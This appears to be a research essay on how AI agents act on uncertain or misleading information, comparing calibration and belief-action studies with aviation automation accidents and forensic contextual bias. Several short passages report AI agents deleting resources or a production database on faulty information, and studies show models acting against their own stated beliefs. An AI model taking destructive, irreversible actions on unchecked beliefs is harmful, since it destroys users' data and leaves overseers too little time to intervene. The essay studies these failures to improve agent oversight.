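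Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the royal one, and it was right once. If its probabilities had been accurate, it should have been right about 31 times or more. Other models did better, up to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these samples are too small to rank them. A separate benchmark had already placed Flash-Lite last of 15 models for calibration, so its result here is probably among the worst.

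Captured pieces are also an unrepresentative sample, since a player may be able to capture a piece partly because it isn't the one that matters. Once the royal piece could move, no method that Joshi tried reliably beat an even guess at its location, including a program with access to the game's hidden records. But that difficulty doesn't justify the model's confidence, because when nobody can work out where a piece is, the model should give each candidate a low probability.

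The model's moves often didn't match its stated beliefs. When it had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 74% of its captures took a piece it hadn't named. It won one game by capturing a piece it had given no chance of being royal, and a test that recorded only the winner would have counted that as a success.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simpler settings (*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, 2025). They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on those events at market odds. The models bet on the side their own estimates favoured at most 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time. Most of the models had bet correctly on a coin toss, so they understood the task. Seeing the market's price doesn't explain bets on the wrong side, because it could reasonably pull a model's estimate towards that price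 but not past it.

The researchers also offered the models a search tool, which they described as reliable, to use when unsure. Choosing whether to search is similar to choosing between deleting and asking. Models tended to search more when they were less confident, but for some the link was almost zero. Across all the experiments, the correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted averaged only 0.17. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven models, but it doesn't support the idea that calibration is enough.

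The mismatch can occur even when nothing is hidden. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze with the full map in view. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. The researchers estimate that the value the model lost by acting against its beliefs fell by about 40% after it had reasoned. So the training that made models worse at admitting gaps in their knowledge may also make them better at acting on what they know.

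Part of the difficulty is that calibration is usually averaged over many answers, while an agent acts mainly on the ones it is most sure of. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements and is perfectly calibrated on 990 of them, but on the other ten it states 99% confidence and is right half the time. Its average calibration error is about half a percentage point, which would look excellent in a published test. But if the agent deletes volumes only when it is at least 99% sure, those ten statements could account for most of its deletions. In Joshi's game, about 99% of the model's shortfall against an even guess at capture time came from its high-confidence captures.

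Long tasks may add to the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that all the models it tested were overconfident about completing their tasks, and that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through the steps. An agent may therefore be least likely to stop and check late in a task, when it has made the most assumptions that could be wrong.

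## Aircraft automation: one faulty sensor, and crews who were not told

There is often no reliable record of what information an AI agent had when it deleted something it shouldn't have, but aircraft accidents leave a much better one. The flight data recorder on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 stored about 1,100 measurements, so investigators could work out which reading each computer used and what the pilots' displays showed. In that 2009 crash, and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acted on a single faulty sensor while a second sensor on the same aircraft was working.

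### Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the trouble began with a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio signal bounced off the ground.

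The aircraft had two of these altimeters, one on the left and one on the right. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, used the left one's height reading and would switch to the right one only if the left reading was marked as a failure. Soon after take-off, the left altimeter began to give wrong readings. During the approach it gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch. The right altimeter served only as a spare, and the autothrottle never compared the two readings.

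Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare", which cuts the engines to idle. The mode starts when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps (wing panels that extend for landing) are past 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height met the first condition. At 2,000 feet, the pilots extended the flaps and selected a steady rate of descent. This met the remaining conditions, and the engines went to idle.

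The autopilot that was steering used the right-hand altimeter, so it stayed on the correct path down to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain enough lift.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | Descent begins with the engines at idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | Aircraft joins the path to the runway |
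| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed drops below the value the pilots selected |
| 10:25:38 | – | 126 | Frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | – | A pilot sets full power |

A stall occurs when the wings no longer produce enough lift. The first officer reacted to the warning almost at once and pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. The captain took over the controls, and full power came nine seconds after the warning. Boeing's flight tests indicate that a stalled 737-800 needs 500 to 800 feet of altitude to recover, and this one had 450 at most. In simulator tests, crews who set full power immediately could keep flying.

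### What the pilots knew

The pilots knew an altimeter was faulty. The captain's display showed −8 feet, the landing gear alarm had sounded several times at heights where it should not have, and the captain had said "radio altimeter". The safety pilot, a third pilot on board because the first officer was still in training, mentioned the failure again during the descent.

The pilots didn't know that the autothrottle depended on the faulty left altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board found no mention of this connection in the Boeing 737 manuals and training documents for pilots. The manuals did explain that the right altimeter supplies the height when the right autopilot is engaged, so a careful reader could easily have concluded that the left one no longer mattered.

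The word "RETARD" did appear on both pilots' displays. This was the only cockpit indication that pointed to the autothrottle, and research from the 1990s had already found that pilots tend not to look at these mode labels. The approach also made the error harder to notice. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the normal path and had to lose height and speed, so the crew expected idle power for about 75 of the last 100 seconds before the stall warning. After that, they would have had to notice that the engines had not sped up, and people are bad at noticing when something doesn't happen.

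The missing information about this connection made the accident possible, but it also took an overloaded crew. The airspeed was on display throughout, and for 24 seconds it was below the value the pilots had selected. They were busy with a landing checklist that they should have finished earlier. The airline's rules required them to abandon the landing at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet stable and ready to land. On each of the two previous days the same aircraft had entered the same mode by mistake, and both crews switched off the autothrottle and landed safely.

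### A check that other aircraft already had

The two altimeters differed by nearly 2,000 feet, so a simple comparison would have exposed the error. From 2006, new 737s came with software that made this comparison and allowed the retard mode only if the two heights were within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle from a different manufacturer that couldn't run the software. Of Turkish Airlines' 52 aircraft of this type, 12 arrived with the check installed. Tests after the crash found that even the newer software didn't always prevent the retard mode from activating wrongly.

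Boeing had known about the problem since at least 2004, when its safety board reviewed two flights in which negative height readings had made the engines go to idle at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided that this was not a safety problem, in part because pilots would have enough warning to step in. Boeing's manual for preparing a flight did forbid using the autothrottle for landing if an altimeter was broken before departure. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked whether that rule should also apply in the air. Boeing objected that a checklist needs a clear alert to trigger it, and that the purpose of a backup is to let the flight continue with its systems on. That reasoning holds for a failure that the aircraft detects, but not for an altimeter that marks its own wrong readings as valid, because then the backup never takes over.

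Boeing also had incomplete information about the fleet. Recordings from the accident aircraft contain 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, but pilots reported only a small number of them. Some were outside the range the display shows. In other cases the crew saw a fault, couldn't reproduce it on the ground, and didn't write it down. Like the agent with half an access log, a manufacturer that estimates risk from such reports can mistake missing records for an absence of problems.

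### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this made the system vulnerable to errors from that sensor.

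On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, could not distinguish this reading from an approaching stall and pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain's control column shook from take-off. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* describes a message warning that the two airspeed readings disagreed, with 164 knots on one side and 173 on the other. No message mentioned MCAS, and the head of the Indonesian investigation said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had covered it, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

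The aircraft therefore already compared the readings from its two sides to warn the pilots, but it didn't use any such comparison to decide whether to push the nose down.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the night before with the same faulty sensor. They stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, a standard step when the tail moves when it shouldn't. According to an extract from the Indonesian report posted on FlightAware, they reported some of the faults after landing but left out the shaking column and the fact that they had cut the power. They also couldn't report the "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which should have told them that the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed, because it didn't work on their aircraft. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but because of a mistake in development, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional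 gauge. The repair instructions for that alert would have led the mechanics to the faulty sensor. As a result, neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned what was wrong.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) shows that shortly after take-off the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees, while the right never went above 15.3. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the left sensor.

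Only the first of the two MAX crews was ignorant of MCAS, though both are often described that way. The NTSB called the Ethiopian report misleading about this, since Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline with the aircraft four months before the second crash. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the tail motor, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand against the forces on it. They apparently restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became harder and finally impossible. Knowing about a hidden system helps only if the crew still has time and a workable way to act.

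### Why the new MCAS switches itself off

Boeing (2019) described three changes to MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and activates only if they agree. It activates once for each event instead of repeatedly, and it can never move the tail so far that a pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing set the limit for sensor disagreement at 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. The sensors on the two flights differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so the new software would have kept MCAS off both times.

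When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The software can therefore switch MCAS off, but it can't work out the true angle and keep MCAS running. Switching it off is a good choice because pilots rarely need MCAS. The expected loss from flying for an hour without it is tiny compared with the loss from a false activation near the ground.

That reasoning fails when the system that switches off is doing something essential. On Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic three months after flight 1951, ice blocked the airspeed probes and their readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and 228 people died. Detecting faulty information and disconnecting is not enough if the people who take over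 don't have good information either.

A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote fails if two sensors give similar wrong readings. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position during a climb from Bilbao. The computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots recovered it. The pilots had to switch off some of the air data computers to prevent a repeat.

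The value of a second source depends heavily on how independent it is of the first. Suppose that each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or bad maintenance, both fail on about one flight in 10,000. That is a tenth as often as a single sensor fails, but a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

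### Automation surprises

The Dutch Safety Board called what happened to the crew of flight 1951 an "automation surprise", a term from 1990s cockpit research for when an automated system does something its operators don't expect and can't readily explain. *Automation Surprises* (1997), by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, reviews that research and organises much of it around three questions that pilots of highly automated aircraft often ask: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The crew of flight 1951 could have read on their displays what the automation was doing, but none of their documents gave the reason, and without it they had little chance of predicting what the automation would do next.

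The best-known experiments used flight simulators. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a study in which 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a flight of about an hour. Fourteen had an average of 1,011 hours' experience with automated cockpits, and six were just finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around situations that would reveal gaps in the pilots' understanding. An instructor acted as the other pilot and asked questions during quiet periods.

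Most of the pilots handled routine work such as changing the route without difficulty. They did much worse when something unusual happened.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
| --- | --- |
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 said straight away that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
| Which autothrottle modes the display shows during take-off | 5 named both of the main ones |
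| How to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
| Height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |

The first of these closely resembles flight 1951. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the levers forward again after a pilot had pulled them back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step that prevents this, and one of the other four included it without knowing why. On flight 1951 the autothrottle moved the levers in the opposite direction, but the pilots also did not understand how it would behave.

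The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made the markers that depend on it disappear from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a marker is a poor way to tell someone that something is wrong. On flight 1951, the false height reading made two guidance bars vanish from the captain's display during the approach, and no one mentioned it.

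Experience reduced only some kinds of error. Five of the six new pilots entered a target and then forgot to activate the mode that would use it, nine times in total. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did so, once each. But one experienced pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years without meeting the rare situations that would show them what they don't understand.

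The study is good evidence that the gaps existed and were common, but weaker evidence about how to close them. The pilots were volunteers, some of the tests were questions about what they would do, and the researchers did not measure how long the pilots took to notice the lost signal. The study also had no comparison group with better displays, so it can't show how much such displays would have helped.

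### Is the problem feedback or attention?

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) that the problem is poor feedback rather than automation itself. One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft level with increasingly strong corrections but did not alert the crew to them. When it reached its limits and the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Norman suggests that if a first officer had been flying instead, he or she would soon have remarked that the aircraft kept pulling to one side.

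Lisanne Bainbridge had noticed the same effect in factories and power stations. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. The autopilot on flight 1951 did this when it raised the nose, which kept the aircraft on the path the pilots expected while its speed fell.

Bainbridge is less hopeful than Norman. Her main argument is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask the same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice, so their skills fade, and they have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely. She cites studies which found that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when little happens. If she is right, a better display will help only while someone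 is watching it.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mostly to people passively checking an answer instead of actively working one out.

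Flight 1951 supports both Norman's and Bainbridge's arguments. Norman could cite the missing explanation of the autothrottle. He could also cite the speed display, which pilots have to read as a number, whereas the older round dial showed a falling speed at a glance. Bainbridge could cite the 24 seconds in which three qualified pilots had the speed in front of them and none of them looked at it. The Dutch Safety Board recommended assessing an audible low-speed warning, which would reach a pilot who was looking elsewhere.

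### When more warnings make things worse

There is a good deal of evidence against the idea that cockpits should show pilots more. In the opening paper of Sarter and Woods' report, Woods describes control rooms where computers can produce far more data than anyone can interpret, especially when something goes wrong. Operators have to watch a large system through a small screen and fail to find the few facts that matter. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

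The pilots of Lion Air 610 had the same trouble. The Aviation Safety Network lists among the contributing factors the crew's inability to manage the many alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls from air traffic control at the same time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that this assumption followed official guidance, but that Boeing never examined what would happen if the activations kept coming. When regulators allowed the MAX to fly again, Canada required a procedure for stopping the control column from shaking when a false reading had set it off. This takes information away from the crew, or at least a loud signal they already know to be false, and probably makes them safer.

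The crew of flight 1951 also had several warnings before their speed dropped below the value they had selected. The left altimeter caused the landing gear alarm, the second autopilot's failure to engage and the amber speed brake light, but none of these indicated the common cause. The pilots dealt with each one separately or ignored it. A single message that the altimeters disagreed and that the autothrottle was using the left one would have been more useful than all of these warnings. Studies of forensic examiners have found that irrelevant information can do harm even without time pressure.

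This is mostly consistent with Norman's argument, since he asked for appropriate feedback, not more feedback. But it makes his proposal harder to carry out, because a designer has to know in advance which fact the operator will need. Boeing didn't expect anyone to need to know which altimeter fed the autothrottle.

### What carries over to AI agents

The autothrottle on flight 1951 had no way to detect that its altimeter was wrong. Its rule compared that altimeter's reading with 27 feet and ignored the other altimeter, the air-pressure reading of about 2,000 feet and the aircraft's position, still miles from the runway. A capable agent with the same information could easily notice the conflict. In terms of the belief update at the start, a reading of −8 feet is very unlikely if the aircraft is at 2,000 feet and the altimeter works, but quite likely if the altimeter is broken, so the agent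 should conclude that it is broken.

An agent can only do this if it sees more than one source. Restricting its view therefore has a downside that tests of task completion are unlikely to detect, because removing a redundant source changes nothing until the remaining one fails. The agent with half an access log might have noticed the problem if it had also seen last month's bill for the storage volume. For facts that decide whether an irreversible action is safe, designers should probably keep two sources with different origins, even where one would normally be enough.

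Security designs such as FIDES could cross-check two sources without exposing the planner to hostile text. Ordinary software could check whether two hidden values match and pass the planner only the result. An attacker who controls one source could still cause a mismatch and stop the agent, but that would only leave a task undone.

Agents don't necessarily use such disagreements. The agent at DataTalks.Club had been told to identify the duplicates with one tool and was then working from a state file that listed entirely different resources. It could have compared the two but apparently didn't. Language models can also give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so asking a model again is more like reading the left altimeter twice than like reading the right one. A second model may not be much better if it was trained on similar data or reads the same outdated file.

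The fixed controller also has the advantage of responding the same way every time it receives the same inputs. Investigators could therefore run all eight certified versions of the flight software after the crash and establish how each responded to a negative height. Once engineers add a comparison to the controller, it makes that comparison on every flight. An agent that detects a contradiction in one test may miss it in the next because the prompt is worded slightly differently. This is a good reason to put the most important comparisons in ordinary software and use the agent's judgment for contradictions that nobody predicted.

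The research on pilots applies most directly to the people who supervise agents. A user who approves an agent's actions all day is in the position Bainbridge described, with little to do until something goes wrong and then very little time to respond. Boeing counted on pilots to react within seconds. Summer Yue reacted to her agent's deletions within minutes and still had to run to her computer, and at PocketOS the database was gone in nine seconds. An agent can report in plain language that something seems odd, as Norman wanted autopilots to do. But its explanation may not match what led to the action, so the software should also show the user the evidence, such as which log the agent opened and which data centre that log covers.

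## Forensic examiners who decide better with less information

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Other experts confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him before admitting its mistake. Researchers later used the case to test whether knowing more about a case makes fingerprint experts less accurate.

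### Five experts and their own past matches

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience for *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. The experts agreed to be tested at some point in the next year, without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that that expert had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

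A colleague then gave each expert the old pair of prints and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now called the pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one again called it a match.

Five people is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined an old pair without hearing the story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) provides a rough baseline. In that study, 72 examiners took a retest after about seven months, with no misleading context, and repeated 89.1% of their identifications. If each of the five experts had an 11% chance of changing an answer anyway, four or more would do so in only about one experiment in 1,500. Even with a 30% chance,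 it would happen just 3% of the time. So the story almost certainly changed some of the answers, but with a sample of five, the share of examiners it would sway could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

The story was also extreme, since in it the FBI had already admitted that the prints didn't match. An expert who believed the story had an excellent reason to think the same. The mistake was to report that conclusion as if it came from examining the prints.

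### More ordinary information

Slides from the National Academies describe a follow-up in which Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight sets of prints each, with more ordinary background information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. In Ulery's study, 11% of identifications changed without such information. With only six examiners in the follow-up, this small difference could easily be chance.

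In the 2025 paper's own experiment, participants compared an unknown offender's face with those of three possible matches, all innocent. The researchers randomly assigned a history of similar crimes to one of the three. Participants rated that person as looking more like the offender and picked them out more often. A made-up similarity score attributed to the recognition software had much the same effect.

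Larger studies of fingerprint experts found less contextual bias. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) tested 43 experts and 86 medical students on six comparisons. Some participants saw conclusions supposedly from another examiner, described to one group as internationally known. These conclusions influenced the experts less than the students, and mostly made the experts more reluctant to declare a match. *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) varied how much case information experts and students received, and found no benefit from withholding it.

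A 2019 review by Innocence Project researchers covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines and concluded that even experienced examiners may be susceptible to bias. OSAC, the US standards body for forensic science, is more cautious about fingerprints. *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (OSAC, 2025) calls for more research before anyone can say how such information affects examiners. On balance, a strong enough story can clearly change an expert's conclusion, but how often ordinary case information does so is uncertain. In Dror's earlier experiments with students, there was an effect only when the prints were unclear, so most of the risk is probably in difficult cases.

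### Which facts an examiner should not use

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a definition from a US government commission to separate the facts an examiner needs from the rest. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they come from the same finger, and A the hypothesis that they don't. A further fact C is irrelevant to the examiner's task if it changes neither of two probabilities:

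P(E | H, C) = P(E | H) and P(E | A, C) = P(E | A)

A curved surface is relevant because it distorts the print, which changes how similar two prints from the same finger should look, but a confession is irrelevant because it doesn't affect how similar the prints would look, whether or not they came from the same finger.

But a confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. Good's theorem supports this, provided the examiner updates correctly. This causes a problem because the court also hears about the confession. Suppose a jury starts at even odds and thinks a guilty person is ten times as likely to confess as an innocent one. Thompson estimates that examiners in a large accuracy study declared a match about 500 times as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. The jury multiplies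 the two figures and gets odds of 5,000 to 1.

Suppose the confession led the examiner to accept a weaker resemblance as a match. In Thompson's model, lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation cuts the 500 to about 39. The correct odds are then 390 to 1, but the jury still thinks they are 5,000 to 1 because it has counted the confession twice. The court may therefore make more errors even though the examiner makes fewer, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

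Hiding the confession from the examiner doesn't always give better results. Thompson also modelled a simple court in which a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. When 90% of suspects were guilty, the lowest threshold he tried gave the best overall results, because it convicted many more guilty people. He still advises against lowering the threshold, because examiners hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, who may give a slanted or incomplete account, and because innocent suspects bear the extra risk.

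The double-counting problem also applies when a second model reviews an agent's actions. If the reviewer reads the agent's explanation first, its approval partly repeats the agent's judgment, and a user who treats the approval as an independent check counts that judgment twice, as the jury does. Approval may be stronger evidence when it comes from a reviewer that sees only the command and the state of the system, even though that reviewer has less information.

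### Linear sequential unmasking

Examiners can't avoid all biasing information, because they have to look at the suspect's print to compare it. Someone who has already seen it may start to find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, and their co-authors proposed a procedure for this problem called linear sequential unmasking:

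1. The examiner receives only the trace from the crime scene, analyses it and writes down the result.
2. The examiner records a confidence level for each judgment, for example green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. Only then does the examiner receive the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. If the comparison exposes a mistake in the first analysis, the examiner may correct it within set limits, and documents every change.

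A 2008 version allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. The 2015 proposal adds limits because documentation only makes bias easier to spot. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It might also allow changes to low-confidence judgments but send changes to high-confidence ones to a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The proposal cites an FBI study in which an examiner who made a false match had substantially revised the analysis after seeing the suspect's print. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order after an official inquiry found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

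An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a pathologist examines the body before reading anything about the death. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarises a tool that helps laboratories apply the method to casework.

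By the end, the examiner has seen everything relevant, so the procedure mainly restricts the order in which they see it. An ideal reasoner would reach the same belief in any order. If the procedure helps, it's because people don't update like ideal reasoners, and because the written first analysis lets others see what the examiner later changed.

### When a withheld fact turns out to matter

Withholding information may deprive examiners of facts they need. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) lists several that fingerprint examiners require, including the surface, the position of the mark and the method used to make it visible. Deciding what to withhold is harder in DNA work. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* argues that scientists can't interpret a result without the circumstances of the case, such as whether a suspect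 had legitimate access to the place where police found the DNA.

The usual solution is to appoint a case manager who knows the whole case, gives the examiner what the task requires and withholds the rest. If the examiner finds an odd distortion and asks about the surface, the case manager can answer without mentioning the confession. The examiner knows that someone is withholding information and whom to ask for it. The crew of flight 1951 had no such help, because nobody on board knew how the autothrottle used the altimeters.

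A case manager can still misjudge what is relevant, and some work is harder to divide this way. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) tested how people classify deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, and those who saw the autopsy first changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances. The wound alone often can't distinguish suicide from homicide, so the circumstances may well deserve more weight, even though the result looks like a failure of sequencing. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) adds that it is unclear how the expanded method would work for investigators at a scene. An investigator who knows nothing about the suspected crime may not know what to collect.

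### Market data that means nothing

Irrelevant information also makes some AI models more likely to answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Unlike the questions with missing passages, these would stay unanswerable however much the model read. A model could give a probability, search the web for information available that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. On 40 questions about share prices, the models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when the question came with a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

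The panel might have contained some useful information, so Aggarwal also tested panels with false figures, taken from the same asset on other dates. The table shows the percentage of cases, across 24 market events, in which the models answered.

| Panel | All 12 models | Three Claude models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, with real figures | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Full, with real figures | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| Full, with false technical indicators | 38.3 | 51.4 |
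| Full, with every figure false | 36.8 | 40.3 |

A completely false panel had almost the same effect as a real one. The Claude models account for most of that effect. Of the other nine models, three answered nearly every time, four never did (though most of one model's output was unreadable), and two responded weakly. The average is therefore a poor guide to AI models in general.

"Answering" was also a fairly mild failure here, because the model was invited to give its best probability estimate and most of its estimates were close to 50%. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%. Still, the forecasts scored slightly worse than answering 50% on every question would have.

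The models could usually recognise the problem when asked. When told to decide, before acting, whether a question was knowable, they called 90% of the full-panel questions unknowable and almost never answered one they had called unknowable. This instruction reduced the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. Deciding first whether a question is knowable resembles the examiner's written first analysis, except that the models could already see the panel.

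Aggarwal then trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some of the unanswerable cases came with a meaningless panel, and Aggarwal paired these with cases where the panel settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing whenever it saw one. The trained model never answered any of the original 40 questions, with or without the panel, and it answered all the matched questions that the panel could settle. The 54.0% comes from 12 other models, most of them far larger, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. With only 40 questions, the true rate at which the trained model answers unanswerable questions could be as high as 9%.

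The training also failed under some conditions. When the prompt left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and 78%. In one run of a variant with slightly less training data, the model gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather. Hiding the panel would avoid these failures, but it would also stop the model from answering questions about the panel, such as whether an indicator is above 42.6. The 12 original models correctly answered 99.9% of the panel questions they attempted, so whether to hide the panel depends on the question.

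### Records that are better left unread

Good's theorem assumes that looking has no drawbacks of its own. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents notice when this assumption fails. In 60 short puzzles, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, the agent can't change any fact it has read.

In one puzzle, a dance troupe can perform only if its dragon head went on the van and the troupe goes to the right gate. A parade notice names the gate. People forget the head 70% of the time, but the agent can go back and load it. If the agent reads only the notice, it always succeeds. If it also looks at a photo taken after the van left, it has a 70% chance of seeing the head still in the hall, and then the agent can't load the head. Looking at the photo therefore cuts its chance of success to 30%.

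Half of the puzzles contain a trap like this photo, and the table gives percentages for those 30. Perfect play would have succeeded 91% of the time under the rule.

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read the trap under the rule | Succeeded under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 76 |
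| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 45 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After reading a trap, they nearly always gave up the blocked change or tried it while saying it would fail. In one puzzle, Haiku worked out that acting at once had a 60% chance of success and that a photo might make success impossible, but it looked anyway, without ever comparing the two options.

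Reminders helped these three models but not GPT-4o-mini. When the rule included a sentence saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, the three models' trap reads fell by between a third and a half. With a similar note under every record, they read the trap in only 1% to 6% of episodes and still read the records they needed.

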